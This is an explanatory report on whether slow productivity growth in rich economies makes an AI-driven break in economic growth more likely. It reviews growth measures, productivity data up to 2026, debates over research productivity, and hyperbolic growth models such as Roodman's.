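# Does technological stagnation make an AI-driven break in growth more likely?

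## What the claim says and how to test it

Technological stagnation is a long period in which productivity in the richest economies grows clearly more slowly than it did before. Some writers think the rich world has been in such a period for decades. Some of them also think this slowdown makes it more likely that artificial intelligence will cause a break in growth, meaning a sudden and very large increase in the rate of economic growth.

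The economist Tyler Cowen described the picture behind this claim in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that Americans have lived with "an absence of truly radical technological change" for his entire life, and that AI is about to end that. He does not argue that this absence made a turbulent future more likely, though it is easy to read that stronger claim into his contrast between the two.

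### Growth, and growth that speeds up

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. Output can rise because a country has more workers or more machines. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3% in a year and extra labour and capital account for 2 percentage points of that, total factor productivity grew by about 1%. Economists use it as a gauge of technology, but it is a rough one because it also includes any errors in measuring labour and capital.

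Growth compounds, so a small difference in the yearly rate makes a large difference in how long output takes to double. At low rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years |
| 2% | 35 years |
| 3% | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

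The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Part of that growth comes from rising population, and part comes from poorer countries catching up by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. Catch-up growth can be very fast, although Davidson notes in the full study, published by his then employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), that even China never sustained more than 10% a year. Coefficient Giving defines the frontier as the country or group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. Output per person there has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Frontier economies have nobody to copy, so their growth has to come from new technology. The stagnation claim is about these economies. World output can keep rising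 briskly for decades while frontier growth slows, so long as enough large countries are still catching up.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. If the percentage rises as the economy gets larger, growth is superexponential. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics for the capability of AI systems, and it applies directly to output too. Suppose a quantity A grows at a speed of k × A^p, where k is a constant. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and hyperbolic if p is above 1. Under hyperbolic growth, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, when p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, and the total never exceeds 200 years however many doublings there are.

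Superexponential growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. In Ord's counterexample, A grows at a speed of A × log(A), so each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. The doublings get shorter, but only roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. That series has no finite sum, so A never reaches infinity. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Hyperbolic formulas are useful, if at all, for the period before some limit takes hold.

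An economy on a hyperbolic curve can go from 3% to 30% growth within a few decades without leaving the curve, but someone living through it would still call it a "break".

### Three ways to measure a sharp break

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of forecasts of runaway machine intelligence, splits them into three parts: a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerated rate, and a claim that this will produce a discontinuity in human history. For the stagnation claim, the natural quantity is output. A sharp break is then a rise in output's growth rate to several times its former level within about a decade, without a long period of intermediate growth. "Several times" and "about a decade" are imprecise, and writers on the subject have used more exact measures.

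The simplest test for a break is a fixed threshold. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that it does not change with circumstances. But growth could climb slowly past 30% over a century without any break, and a sharp acceleration that stopped short of 30% would not count.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth rises greatly but stays below the threshold for explosive growth. Growth climbs evenly from 2.07% a year in 2026 to 18% in 2045 and stays there. Halfway through the climb, it is near 10%, about five times the starting rate, and most people would surely consider that an enormous change. In the paper's modest scenario, built on estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year.

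In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, which asks whether world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano calls the takeoff slow if the four-year doubling comes first, and fast if output doubles in a single year without one beforehand. He and Yudkowsky have long disputed whether to expect the four-year doubling.

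The word "slow" can mislead here, because growth of 19% is more than six times today's rate and would be a sharp break by the definition above if it arrived within ten years. Christiano's test distinguishes a steep rise in growth from a sudden jump. It doesn't cover the case where growth stays ordinary, because an economy that keeps growing at 3% never has a one-year doubling to test.

We can also apply the test to the past by using longer periods and asking whether output ever doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked this against estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and most likely between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, each time without a fast enough earlier doubling. The figures for those millennia are sparse.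 The Industrial Revolution was not one of the cases, so it was gradual by this measure.

The result also depends on how AI output combines with human output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, describes a world in which AI improves steadily but starts as such a small share of the economy that it barely affects GDP until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output had risen from nearly nothing to 100% of human output. Together with some ordinary human growth, that had more than doubled the total, so the takeoff counts as slow.

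If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling comes as AI goes from 12.5% to 125% of human output. Over the previous four years, total output rose by only about an eighth beyond its usual growth. The test therefore gives opposite results for threefold and tenfold annual growth, even though growth is perfectly smooth in both cases.

The third and loosest measure is a change of growth mode. The economist Robin Hanson developed the idea of a growth mode, which is a long era with its own typical growth rate, such as foraging, farming or industry. A break in this sense means that the economy moves from one typical rate to a much higher one and stays there. The Industrial Revolution easily qualifies, though it fails Christiano's test and growth never came near 30% a year. This measure works best in hindsight, because five years of rapid growth might be a new era or a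 boom, and it would take more years to tell which.

All three measure output. Christiano thinks output is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using it that way. An AI system could, in principle, become extremely dangerous while GDP stayed on its old trend. So even if we knew whether AI will break the growth trend, we wouldn't know how capable or dangerous it will become.

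### Three things the claim could mean

"Stagnation makes an AI-driven break more likely" can mean that slow growth is evidence about how growth works, and so about future growth. Davidson makes this kind of argument in the study for Open Philanthropy. Models that explain the long acceleration before 1900 predict faster growth than the world has had since 1960, and he thinks the most likely reason is that a feedback loop broke, one that AI could restore. The record can also be evidence against a break. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* the economist Matt Clancy observes that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world while American growth stayed at around 2% a year. If those technologies didn't change the growth rate, it's fair to ask why AI would.

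The claim can also be causal, meaning that slow growth, or whatever produces it, makes AI arrive sooner or makes its effects more sudden. Eli Dourado, for example, blames the stagnation of housing, energy, transport and medicine largely on regulation and politics, which better software does not fix. In *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a reader of Dourado's essay concluded that AI may hardly change the economy until it is capable of taking over the world, and became more open to a discontinuous takeoff as a result. A commenter replied that the argument concerns only sudden economic effects and gives no reason to expect the technology itself to advance suddenly.

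Stagnation could also delay an AI-driven break in growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that rising wages encourage automation, because a robot that is too expensive today becomes worth building once human labour costs enough. Stagnation usually means slower wage growth, which would weaken this incentive to automate.

The last possibility is that stagnation only lowers the baseline, which makes the same AI-driven growth look like a sharper break. If AI pushes growth to 20% a year, that is a tenfold increase from a 2% baseline but a twentyfold increase from a 1% baseline, even though output doubles every 3.8 years in both cases. A fixed threshold of 30% a year removes this difference, because 20% growth falls short of it regardless of the baseline.

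If transformative AI is defined relative to the current growth rate, stagnation would make it "more likely" simply by lowering the threshold. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI as software that causes a "tenfold acceleration" in world growth. If the world is growing at 3%, that requires 30% growth. If growth has fallen to 1.5%, 15% is enough.

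Even this effect depends on how AI changes growth. In the example above, AI raises growth to 20% regardless of the baseline. If AI instead multiplies existing growth by ten, an economy growing at 2% reaches 20%, while one growing at 1% reaches only 10%. The relative jump is then the same for both, and the stagnant economy ends up further from explosive growth.

The baseline reading is true by arithmetic, and it would be just as true of fusion power or an alien landing, so we can't learn anything about AI from it. It may well matter for how a society copes, though. Cowen's point is partly psychological: hardly anyone alive is prepared for an era of radical change, and people who have only known calm will find the same change more disorienting.

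### The comparison that matters

The claim does concern AI when it is read as being about evidence or about causes. On either reading, it is true if a sharp break in growth is more likely given that growth has been slow than it would have been had growth stayed fast.

A high probability of an AI-driven break in growth does not by itself establish that stagnation makes one more likely. In 2021 Davidson gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would drive explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance that the world economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100, according to an older copy of his summary at Open Philanthropy. Neither number measures how slow growth affects the chance of a break. Someone who would put that chance at 30% whether or not growth had slowed should reject the claim, even though they expect a great deal from AI.

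A fair comparison has to use the same definition of a break, such as growth of 30% a year, for both the stagnant world and the fast-growing one. Otherwise the baseline effect returns. It also has to compare the two worlds at the same date. If productivity had kept growing at its old pace, the world would be richer, with more to spend on research and computers, and might already have built advanced AI. An argument that slow growth hastens a break has to show that stagnation encourages AI development enough to outweigh that head start.

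## Whether technological progress has really slowed

In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argues that the United States grew rich on "low-hanging fruit", gains that were easy to get but available only once. The country had free land to settle, clever children who had never been to a good school, and powerful new technologies to spread through the economy. By the early 1970s, he argues, it had used up most of these, and growth slowed.

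Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made a longer and gloomier case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the progress of the century after 1870 cannot be repeated. Electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed nearly every part of daily life, and changes such as no longer having to carry water from a well can happen only once. Computers came later and changed less of daily life, mostly communication, entertainment and office work.

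Cowen predicts in his subtitle that America will eventually "feel better", while Gordon expects slow growth to last. The investor Peter Thiel argues that software advanced while energy, transport and medicine stood still. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* rejects this contrast, arguing that software is reshaping those industries too.

### Fast and slow eras since the war

The most up-to-date figures are for labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It is a different thing from total factor productivity, and the difference matters a good deal for the last few years. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two are related like this:

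growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Capital's share of income is roughly a third. So if firms give each worker 3% more equipment, output per hour rises by about 1% even if nobody has invented anything.

In his speech *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, John Williams (2026), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identifies two eras of fast productivity growth in the United States. The first ran from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s, and the second from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Labour productivity grew by around 3% a year in both eras and by around 1.5% a year at other times. Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at the faster rate and about 47 years at the slower one.

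The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) gives similar numbers for American businesses, with output per hour growing by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022.

The slowdown was real and large, but it came in two parts, with a decade of fast growth in between. In that decade, computers and the internet brought productivity growth all the way back to its postwar rate, which counts against the view that growth that fast could not happen again. Gordon can answer that the gain was a one-off and faded within ten years. That is true, but the postwar boom was also a one-off gain that faded, after 25 years.

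### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The most influential explanation for the slowdown is that each new idea costs more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity found in many models of growth:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers. Growth is the rate of improvement in whatever measure suits the case, such as crop yields, the density of transistors on a chip, or total factor productivity for the whole economy. The number of researchers is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

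A well-known example of falling research productivity is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. The doublings kept coming at about the same pace for decades, but each one now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in this field therefore halved about every 11 years over some 45 years.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that the effective number of researchers in the American economy rose about 23-fold after the 1930s. Growth in total factor productivity fell over the same period, so research productivity, or growth per effective researcher, fell by a factor of about 41. A follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the science and technology blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and also found a decline.

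Falling research productivity is different from stagnation, as chips show. Chip density improved at a fast, steady rate, but the industry spent more and more to keep it going. As Nintil observes, Bloom and his co-authors mostly sidestep the argument about whether progress has slowed and ask how much research it takes to keep progress at its old pace. An economy can grow fast despite falling research productivity for as long as it can keep adding researchers.

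The finding also doesn't explain when growth sped up and slowed down. If ideas have been getting harder to find since the 1930s, they were getting harder to find during the postwar boom and the boom of the late 1990s too. A steady trend can't by itself make growth halve, double and halve again. Something else would have to contribute, such as a slower expansion of research in the bad decades or an unusually useful technology in the good ones.

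A newer study disputes that research productivity has fallen.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) follows the patenting of every firm in the United States over 45 years. It uses these data to separate two steps between research and growth: how many patents firms get for their research, and how much a firm's productivity grows when its patenting grows.

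Neither the step from R&D to patents nor the step from patents to productivity growth shows the decline that Bloom's team would lead us to expect. Average patents per unit of R&D have risen, and a given percentage increase in R&D brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. Firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in labour productivity, and the strength of that link has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has fallen. Firms therefore seem to get as much growth from inventing as they used to, but less from everything else.

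The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that R&D has risen a great deal and growth has not risen with it. Bloom's team attributes the whole shortfall to falling research productivity because their method doesn't separate out other causes. If growth fell because firms became slower to copy each other, or because regulation stopped them from building, the calculation would still show a fall in research productivity. As an essay in Asterisk puts it, ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

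The newer study's weak point is that it uses patents to count ideas. A firm today can file ten patents on what it would have filed as one in 1980, which would raise patents per researcher without any more invention. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence against this, since worthless patents should weaken it. But the link is at the level of individual firms, and a firm that patents a better product may grow by taking customers from a rival. Its own productivity can then rise while the economy's barely changes.

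Who is right matters in practice because it affects how much AI could help. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, points out that if low gains per researcher are the main constraint, a large supply of artificial researchers is the right remedy. If the main constraint comes after the research stage, more researchers would help much less.

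### The dispute over disruptive papers and patents

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined almost 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that new work had become much less disruptive over the decades. This looked like separate evidence of a slowdown. Journalists and stagnation theorists cited the result because it seemed to show that science itself was slowing.

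Their measure, the CD index, uses citations to judge whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. Take a paper and look at everything published in the next five years. Some later papers cite it and none of the works it cites (call their number F). Some cite both it and at least one of those works (B). Others cite those works but skip the paper itself (R). The index is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

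and runs from −1 to 1. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete should score high, because people stop citing what came before. If 20 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite it together with its sources and 10 cite only the sources, it scores 10/40, or 0.25.

The formula is unreliable when a paper has no references. Nobody can cite its sources, so B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found many such entries in the data. A bug in the plotting software had dropped the highest values from the original charts without warning, which hid 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, but Park's team still included them in the averages.

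Most of these perfect scores came from errors in the database. Holst's team drew random samples of the entries with no references and looked up the original documents. In 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents, the original contained references that were missing from the database. Such gaps are rarer in more recent records, so the number of false perfect scores falls over time, which lowers the average. When Holst's team removed the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

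Park, Leahey and Funk responded to an earlier version of the critique by pointing to the robustness checks in their paper. One of these, a regression that adjusted for the number of references, treated that number as a continuous variable and so missed the jump at zero. Adding a yes-or-no variable for "no references" raised the share of variation explained from 15% to 95% for papers and from 10% to 52% for patents.

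The other check used a simulation to shuffle the citations at random while keeping each paper's date and number of references. If science had really become less disruptive, the real decline should have been steeper than the decline in the shuffled data. Holst's team found the two were nearly the same. A paper with no recorded references still has none after the shuffle, so it keeps its perfect score.

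This reanalysis seriously undermines the original finding, because if citations assigned at random produce the same decline, we can learn nothing about scientists from the decline. Some of the decline does remain in the patent data, and patents are closer to productivity than papers are. But only 78% of the patents with a perfect score had no recorded references, against 97% of such papers in a comparable database, so it's hard to know what the remaining decline reflects, and it is too weak a basis for a claim about stagnation.

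### What the statistics leave out

The productivity figures are also flawed, because they miss some improvements. When a free map on a phone replaces a paper map, the paper map drops out of GDP and the better one adds almost nothing. Progress may have continued as before in forms that statisticians don't count.

Measurement error can create a false slowdown only if the share of output that statisticians miss keeps rising. If they miss 10% every year, they understate output but still measure its growth rate correctly.

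Uncounted output could explain the whole slowdown only if it was worth some $7 trillion in 2022, or more than $50,000 per American household, on top of whatever statisticians were already missing in 2004. Output per hour in American businesses grew 1.5% a year after 2004. Had it kept growing at 3.3%, it would have been 37% higher by 2022. Businesses produce about three-quarters of American GDP, which was then near $26 trillion, and 37% of their share is about $7 trillion. Free maps, search, video and social media are worth something to people, but it is very hard to believe they are worth $50,000 a year to each household. Even a quarter of the gap would come to over $12,000 per household.

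The timing doesn't fit either. The first slowdown began in the early 1970s, long before there were any free digital services to leave out of the statistics. Measured productivity growth then sped up in the late 1990s, as the internet spread through homes and offices.

Statisticians also missed large benefits in the past. A course of penicillin was worth far more to a patient with blood poisoning than the price counted in GDP. If the unmeasured benefits of smartphones are added to recent growth, those of antibiotics and clean water should be added to the growth of earlier decades, and it isn't obvious that the comparison would then favour the present.

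A more modest version of the objection is surely right: output is a poor measure of how much life has improved, and free services make it a worse one. But this report is about a break in output growth, so the relevant slowdown is also in output growth.

### Constant percentages or constant amounts

A deeper objection is that the growth figures may be accurate without showing that progress has slowed. Economists express growth as a percentage, and if technology improves by the same amount each year, that percentage falls even though progress is steady. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 a year grows by 2% at first. After 50 years it has reached 200 and grows by 1%, and after a century it grows by about 0.7%.

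When Bloom's study first circulated, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, published a short comment on it. The comment, *Should-Read*, accepted that ideas are getting harder to find if the benchmark is a constant percentage of growth per researcher, but asked why that should be the benchmark.

Measuring productivity gains in absolute rather than percentage terms makes the fall in research productivity look only a little smaller. With 23 times as many researchers, the absolute yearly gain in productivity would have to be 23 times larger for each researcher to achieve as much as before, but it has grown by far less than that.

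The objection is much stronger when applied to the slowdown itself. The table below converts the growth rates from Williams and the San Francisco Fed into yearly amounts, with output per hour set at 100 in 1948. The amounts are rough because the rates are rounded averages for slightly different parts of the economy.

| Period | Growth per year | Average gain per year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3% | 4.4 |
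| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.3% | 11.0 |
| 2004–2022 | 1.5% | 6.6 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 13 |

The first two rows show that the percentage rate halved after 1973, but the yearly gain fell only from 4.4 points to 3.7. If the economy had kept adding exactly 4.4 points a year, its growth rate from 1973 to 1995 would have averaged about 1.7%, close to the actual 1.5%. Seen this way, most of the 1970s slowdown comes from dividing the same improvement by a larger base. The supposedly stagnant years after 2004 also added more to output per hour each year than the postwar boom did.

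The rest of the table fits constant yearly gains less well, because the gain tripled in the mid-1990s and then dropped by 40%. Constant gains can't describe the more distant past either. If output per hour had risen by 4.4 points a year before 1948, it would have been zero in about 1925. Even someone who prefers this description therefore has to accept that the yearly gains were much smaller at some point before the war and then grew.

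These figures also measure labour productivity, which includes the effect of investment, whereas the argument is about technology. They still show that the size of the 1970s slowdown depends heavily on whether 3% a year was a normal rate or a high one that a smaller economy could manage for a while. The drop after 2004 appears under either interpretation.

### The pickup since 2023

American productivity growth has since sped up. According to San Francisco Fed figures, output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% over the previous 18 years and 3.3% during the internet boom.

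The official series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which leaves out farms, shows a similar pattern. Productivity grew 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in a Polish newspaper report, Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the newest quarter, July to September 2026, at an annual rate of 3.6%. However, productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

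A single quarter's productivity figure deserves little weight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in August, put second-quarter growth at 1.4%. Three months later the figure was 2.1%.

Some people in Washington credit AI for the gains of 2025. President Trump and Kevin Warsh, his choice to lead the Federal Reserve, have argued that AI can bring back the boom of the 1990s, though the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says his Fed pick and AI will deliver 1990s-like boom* (2026) found many economists sceptical. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, thinks the 2025 gains came from machines that companies bought when workers were scarce during the pandemic, according to Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026).

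The timing gives some support to the sceptics. Productivity began to rise above its old trend in late 2022, and ChatGPT only came out that November. Very few firms can have reorganised their work around it by the following spring.

Industry data suggest the same. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the pickup. Productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the change in overall productivity growth. The reason may be that firms' use of AI is widespread but shallow, as a survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues 2026) found. The executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

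AI may be raising productivity simply because companies are spending enormous sums on it. More equipment per worker raises output per hour even if the equipment is no better than last year's. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) describe the effects so far as investment-led growth, with limited signs of a broad transformation in output or jobs. The San Francisco Fed also credits investment, along with firms making fuller use of the workers and machines they already have.

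Total factor productivity is important here because it strips out the effect of extra equipment. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) compared it with labour productivity in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* and found no strong evidence yet that a period of high growth has begun. Labour productivity had risen quickly, but the San Francisco Fed's index of total factor productivity had grown only modestly. If technological progress had sped up, both should have risen quickly.

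They add that the early stages of the 1990s surge produced the same mixed signals. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, draws a parallel with 1987, when the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their effect appeared in the statistics within ten years.

Economists have a poor record of spotting changes in trend productivity growth as they happen. Productivity growth swings between −2% and 7% from one year to the next, so a change of one or two percentage points in the trend takes years to detect. During the 1970s the White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually, and it made its big cut in 1979, many years after the slowdown began. Williams shows that a standard statistical filter applied to the same data would have moved just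 as slowly, so the delay was not a serious mistake. The three and a half years of good growth after 2022 could therefore reflect either a faster trend or luck.

### How much of the slowdown survives

The evidence supports a narrower slowdown than the one in the popular books. It is best documented for the United States, although according to the essay in Asterisk, productivity growth in advanced economies generally began to falter about fifty years ago. American labour productivity grew at about half its postwar rate from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, returned to that rate for a decade, and then grew at half of it again from about 2005 to 2022.

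Those two slow stretches add up to 40 years. If productivity had grown by 3% a year throughout them instead of 1.5%, an hour of work would now produce about 80% more. This is an upper bound on the loss from stagnation, because it assumes that 3% growth was possible. Someone who thinks technology advances by a constant amount each year would count only the second stretch as a real slowdown, beginning at the end of the internet boom.

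The evidence does not show that people have run out of ideas. Growth per researcher has fallen, but it fell in decades of fast growth as well as slow ones, and firms' patenting has held up. The slow period may also have ended. An argument about AI can safely assume that productivity grew slowly for most of the past half-century, but not that it is still growing slowly in 2026, because the data on total factor productivity have not yet settled that question.

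## The argument that AI would restart an interrupted acceleration

One explanation for the slowdown also gives a reason to expect AI to speed growth up again. On this view, the slow decades interrupted an acceleration that had been going on for thousands of years. The argument has five steps:

1. For thousands of years growth sped up, because more output fed more people and more people had more ideas.
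2. Around 1960 this loop broke. People had fewer children as they got richer (the demographic transition), so extra output stopped producing extra people.
3. Growth stopped speeding up, and then slowed, because the loop had broken.
4. AI can repair the loop, because money can buy more AI researchers in a way that it can't buy more human ones.
5. So the acceleration will resume.

If this is right, stagnation and a future break in growth are closely connected, because growth slowed for lack of what AI would supply.

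### How people and ideas fed each other

Any number of families can use a better way of ploughing without leaving less for others, so an idea is worth more in a large population. A large population also comes up with more ideas. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces this second point to the economist Simon Kuznets, who observed in 1960 that more people means more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone.

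Until about 1800, most of the gains from new ideas went into feeding more people. Living standards barely rose because population grew until the average person was back near subsistence, as Thomas Malthus described. Better farming supported more farmers, some of whom improved farming further.

In a plain-language account of his work for Open Philanthropy, Roodman uses a simple example to show why such a loop speeds up. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy then adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input goes from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Without better technology,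 output would have only doubled each generation.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot found this pattern in world population in 1960. They collected 24 estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted an equation that Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives as

dN/dt = a × N^(1+k)

Here N is population, dN/dt is the number of people added per year, and a is a constant. The best-fitting value of k was close to 1, which means that the percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The three men gave that date, half as a joke, as Friday 13 November 2026.

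Michael Kremer built an economic model of the loop in 1993. He mostly assumed that income per person stays at subsistence, so that population rises only as fast as technology allows, and that technology improves faster when there are more people to improve it. Population should then grow faster as it gets larger. Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates from one million BC to 1990. According to Roodman, when Kremer used only the figures up to 1960, just before birth rates began to fall worldwide, his estimate implied that doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3.

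### Why the acceleration stopped

World output growth accelerated in a similar way, then slowed. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year doubling test, lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
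| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| Not yet finished when he wrote | more than 20 |

Christiano bets that the acceleration will resume, though he has little idea whether this will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In his illustration, one doubling takes 20 years and the next ones take ten, five, two and one. He accepts that this is speculative but thinks it is less so than assuming that the trend of the last 40 years will continue forever. He argues that extrapolating the recent trend feels like common sense because we have lived through it, but that this doesn't make it safer.

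A commenter on his post drew the opposite lesson from similar figures, suggesting that the world economy may never again grow as fast as it once did. It has doubled about three times since 1965, yet its growth rate fell from around 6% to around 3.5%. In earlier history, three doublings had almost always brought faster growth.

The list shows two trends but no reason to prefer either. The blogger Scott Alexander offered a reason in a 2019 essay that drew heavily on conversations with Christiano. He argued that in the old economy, money bought food, which supported more people, some of whom invented things. In the industrial economy, money went into machines instead. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but it can't invent a better tractor. Once richer families began having fewer children, the only way to turn money into researchers was to send more of the existing population to university.

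If AI systems can do research, a richer world can build more of them, and their discoveries will make it richer still. Alexander thought this could bring back hyperbolic growth even if the AI was not much smarter than a person. He expected the process to hit some other limit eventually, but only after things had become very strange.

### Roodman's equation

Roodman made the most careful attempt to measure the old acceleration. Without its random part, and leaving out a very small allowance for decay, his model is

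g = s × y^B

where g is the growth rate of world output, y is the level of output, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, it is hyperbolic.

His data run from 10,000 BC, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when it reaches $73.6 trillion. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold.

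Roodman builds chance into the model because shocks such as plagues and wars have lasting effects when growth feeds on itself. A plague that delays the invention of the wheel also delays everything built on it. His version adds a random shock at every instant and lets the effects compound. Applying shocks continuously also suits the unevenly spaced data, in which the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. When he ran the fitted model 20 times from 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC in one run and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

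He had also hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the fitted model it is practically certain. Starting from output in 2019, the probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date is 2047. His other choices of data give medians from 2041 to 2073. The same model fitted to population instead of output gives a median of 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen so much.

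Output can't become infinite, so the date needs interpretation. In physics, an equation that gives an infinite result usually leaves out something that has begun to matter. Roodman suggests that his own equation leaves out the time new ideas take to spread, the way people change their behaviour when circumstances change, and the Earth's limited energy and resources. When he let growth use up natural resources in one simulation, the boom turned into a collapse.

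He therefore treats 2047 as a sign of where the economy is heading, not as a precise forecast. An economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and might shoot upwards or crash. If it shoots upwards, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

### Why slow growth postpones the explosion

Without chance, we can work out the time to infinity in a few lines. If output grows at rate g, then y^B grows at rate B × g. The growth rate g is just s times y^B, so it also grows at rate B × g:

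dg/dt = B × g²

It is easier to see what this means by following 1/g, which falls by exactly B each year:

d(1/g)/dt = −B

The growth rate becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero. Since 1/g starts at one divided by today's growth rate and loses B every year, the wait is

time to infinity = 1 / (B × g)

At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3. With B at 0.55, it falls to zero in about 61 years. The table lists this time for other starting growth rates, and the time until growth reaches 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

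| Growth today | Years until 30% growth | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 176 | 182 |
| 2% | 85 | 91 |
| 3% | 55 | 61 |
| 7% | 20 | 26 |

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a similar figure based on a different set of estimates, about 200 years from when growth is 1%.

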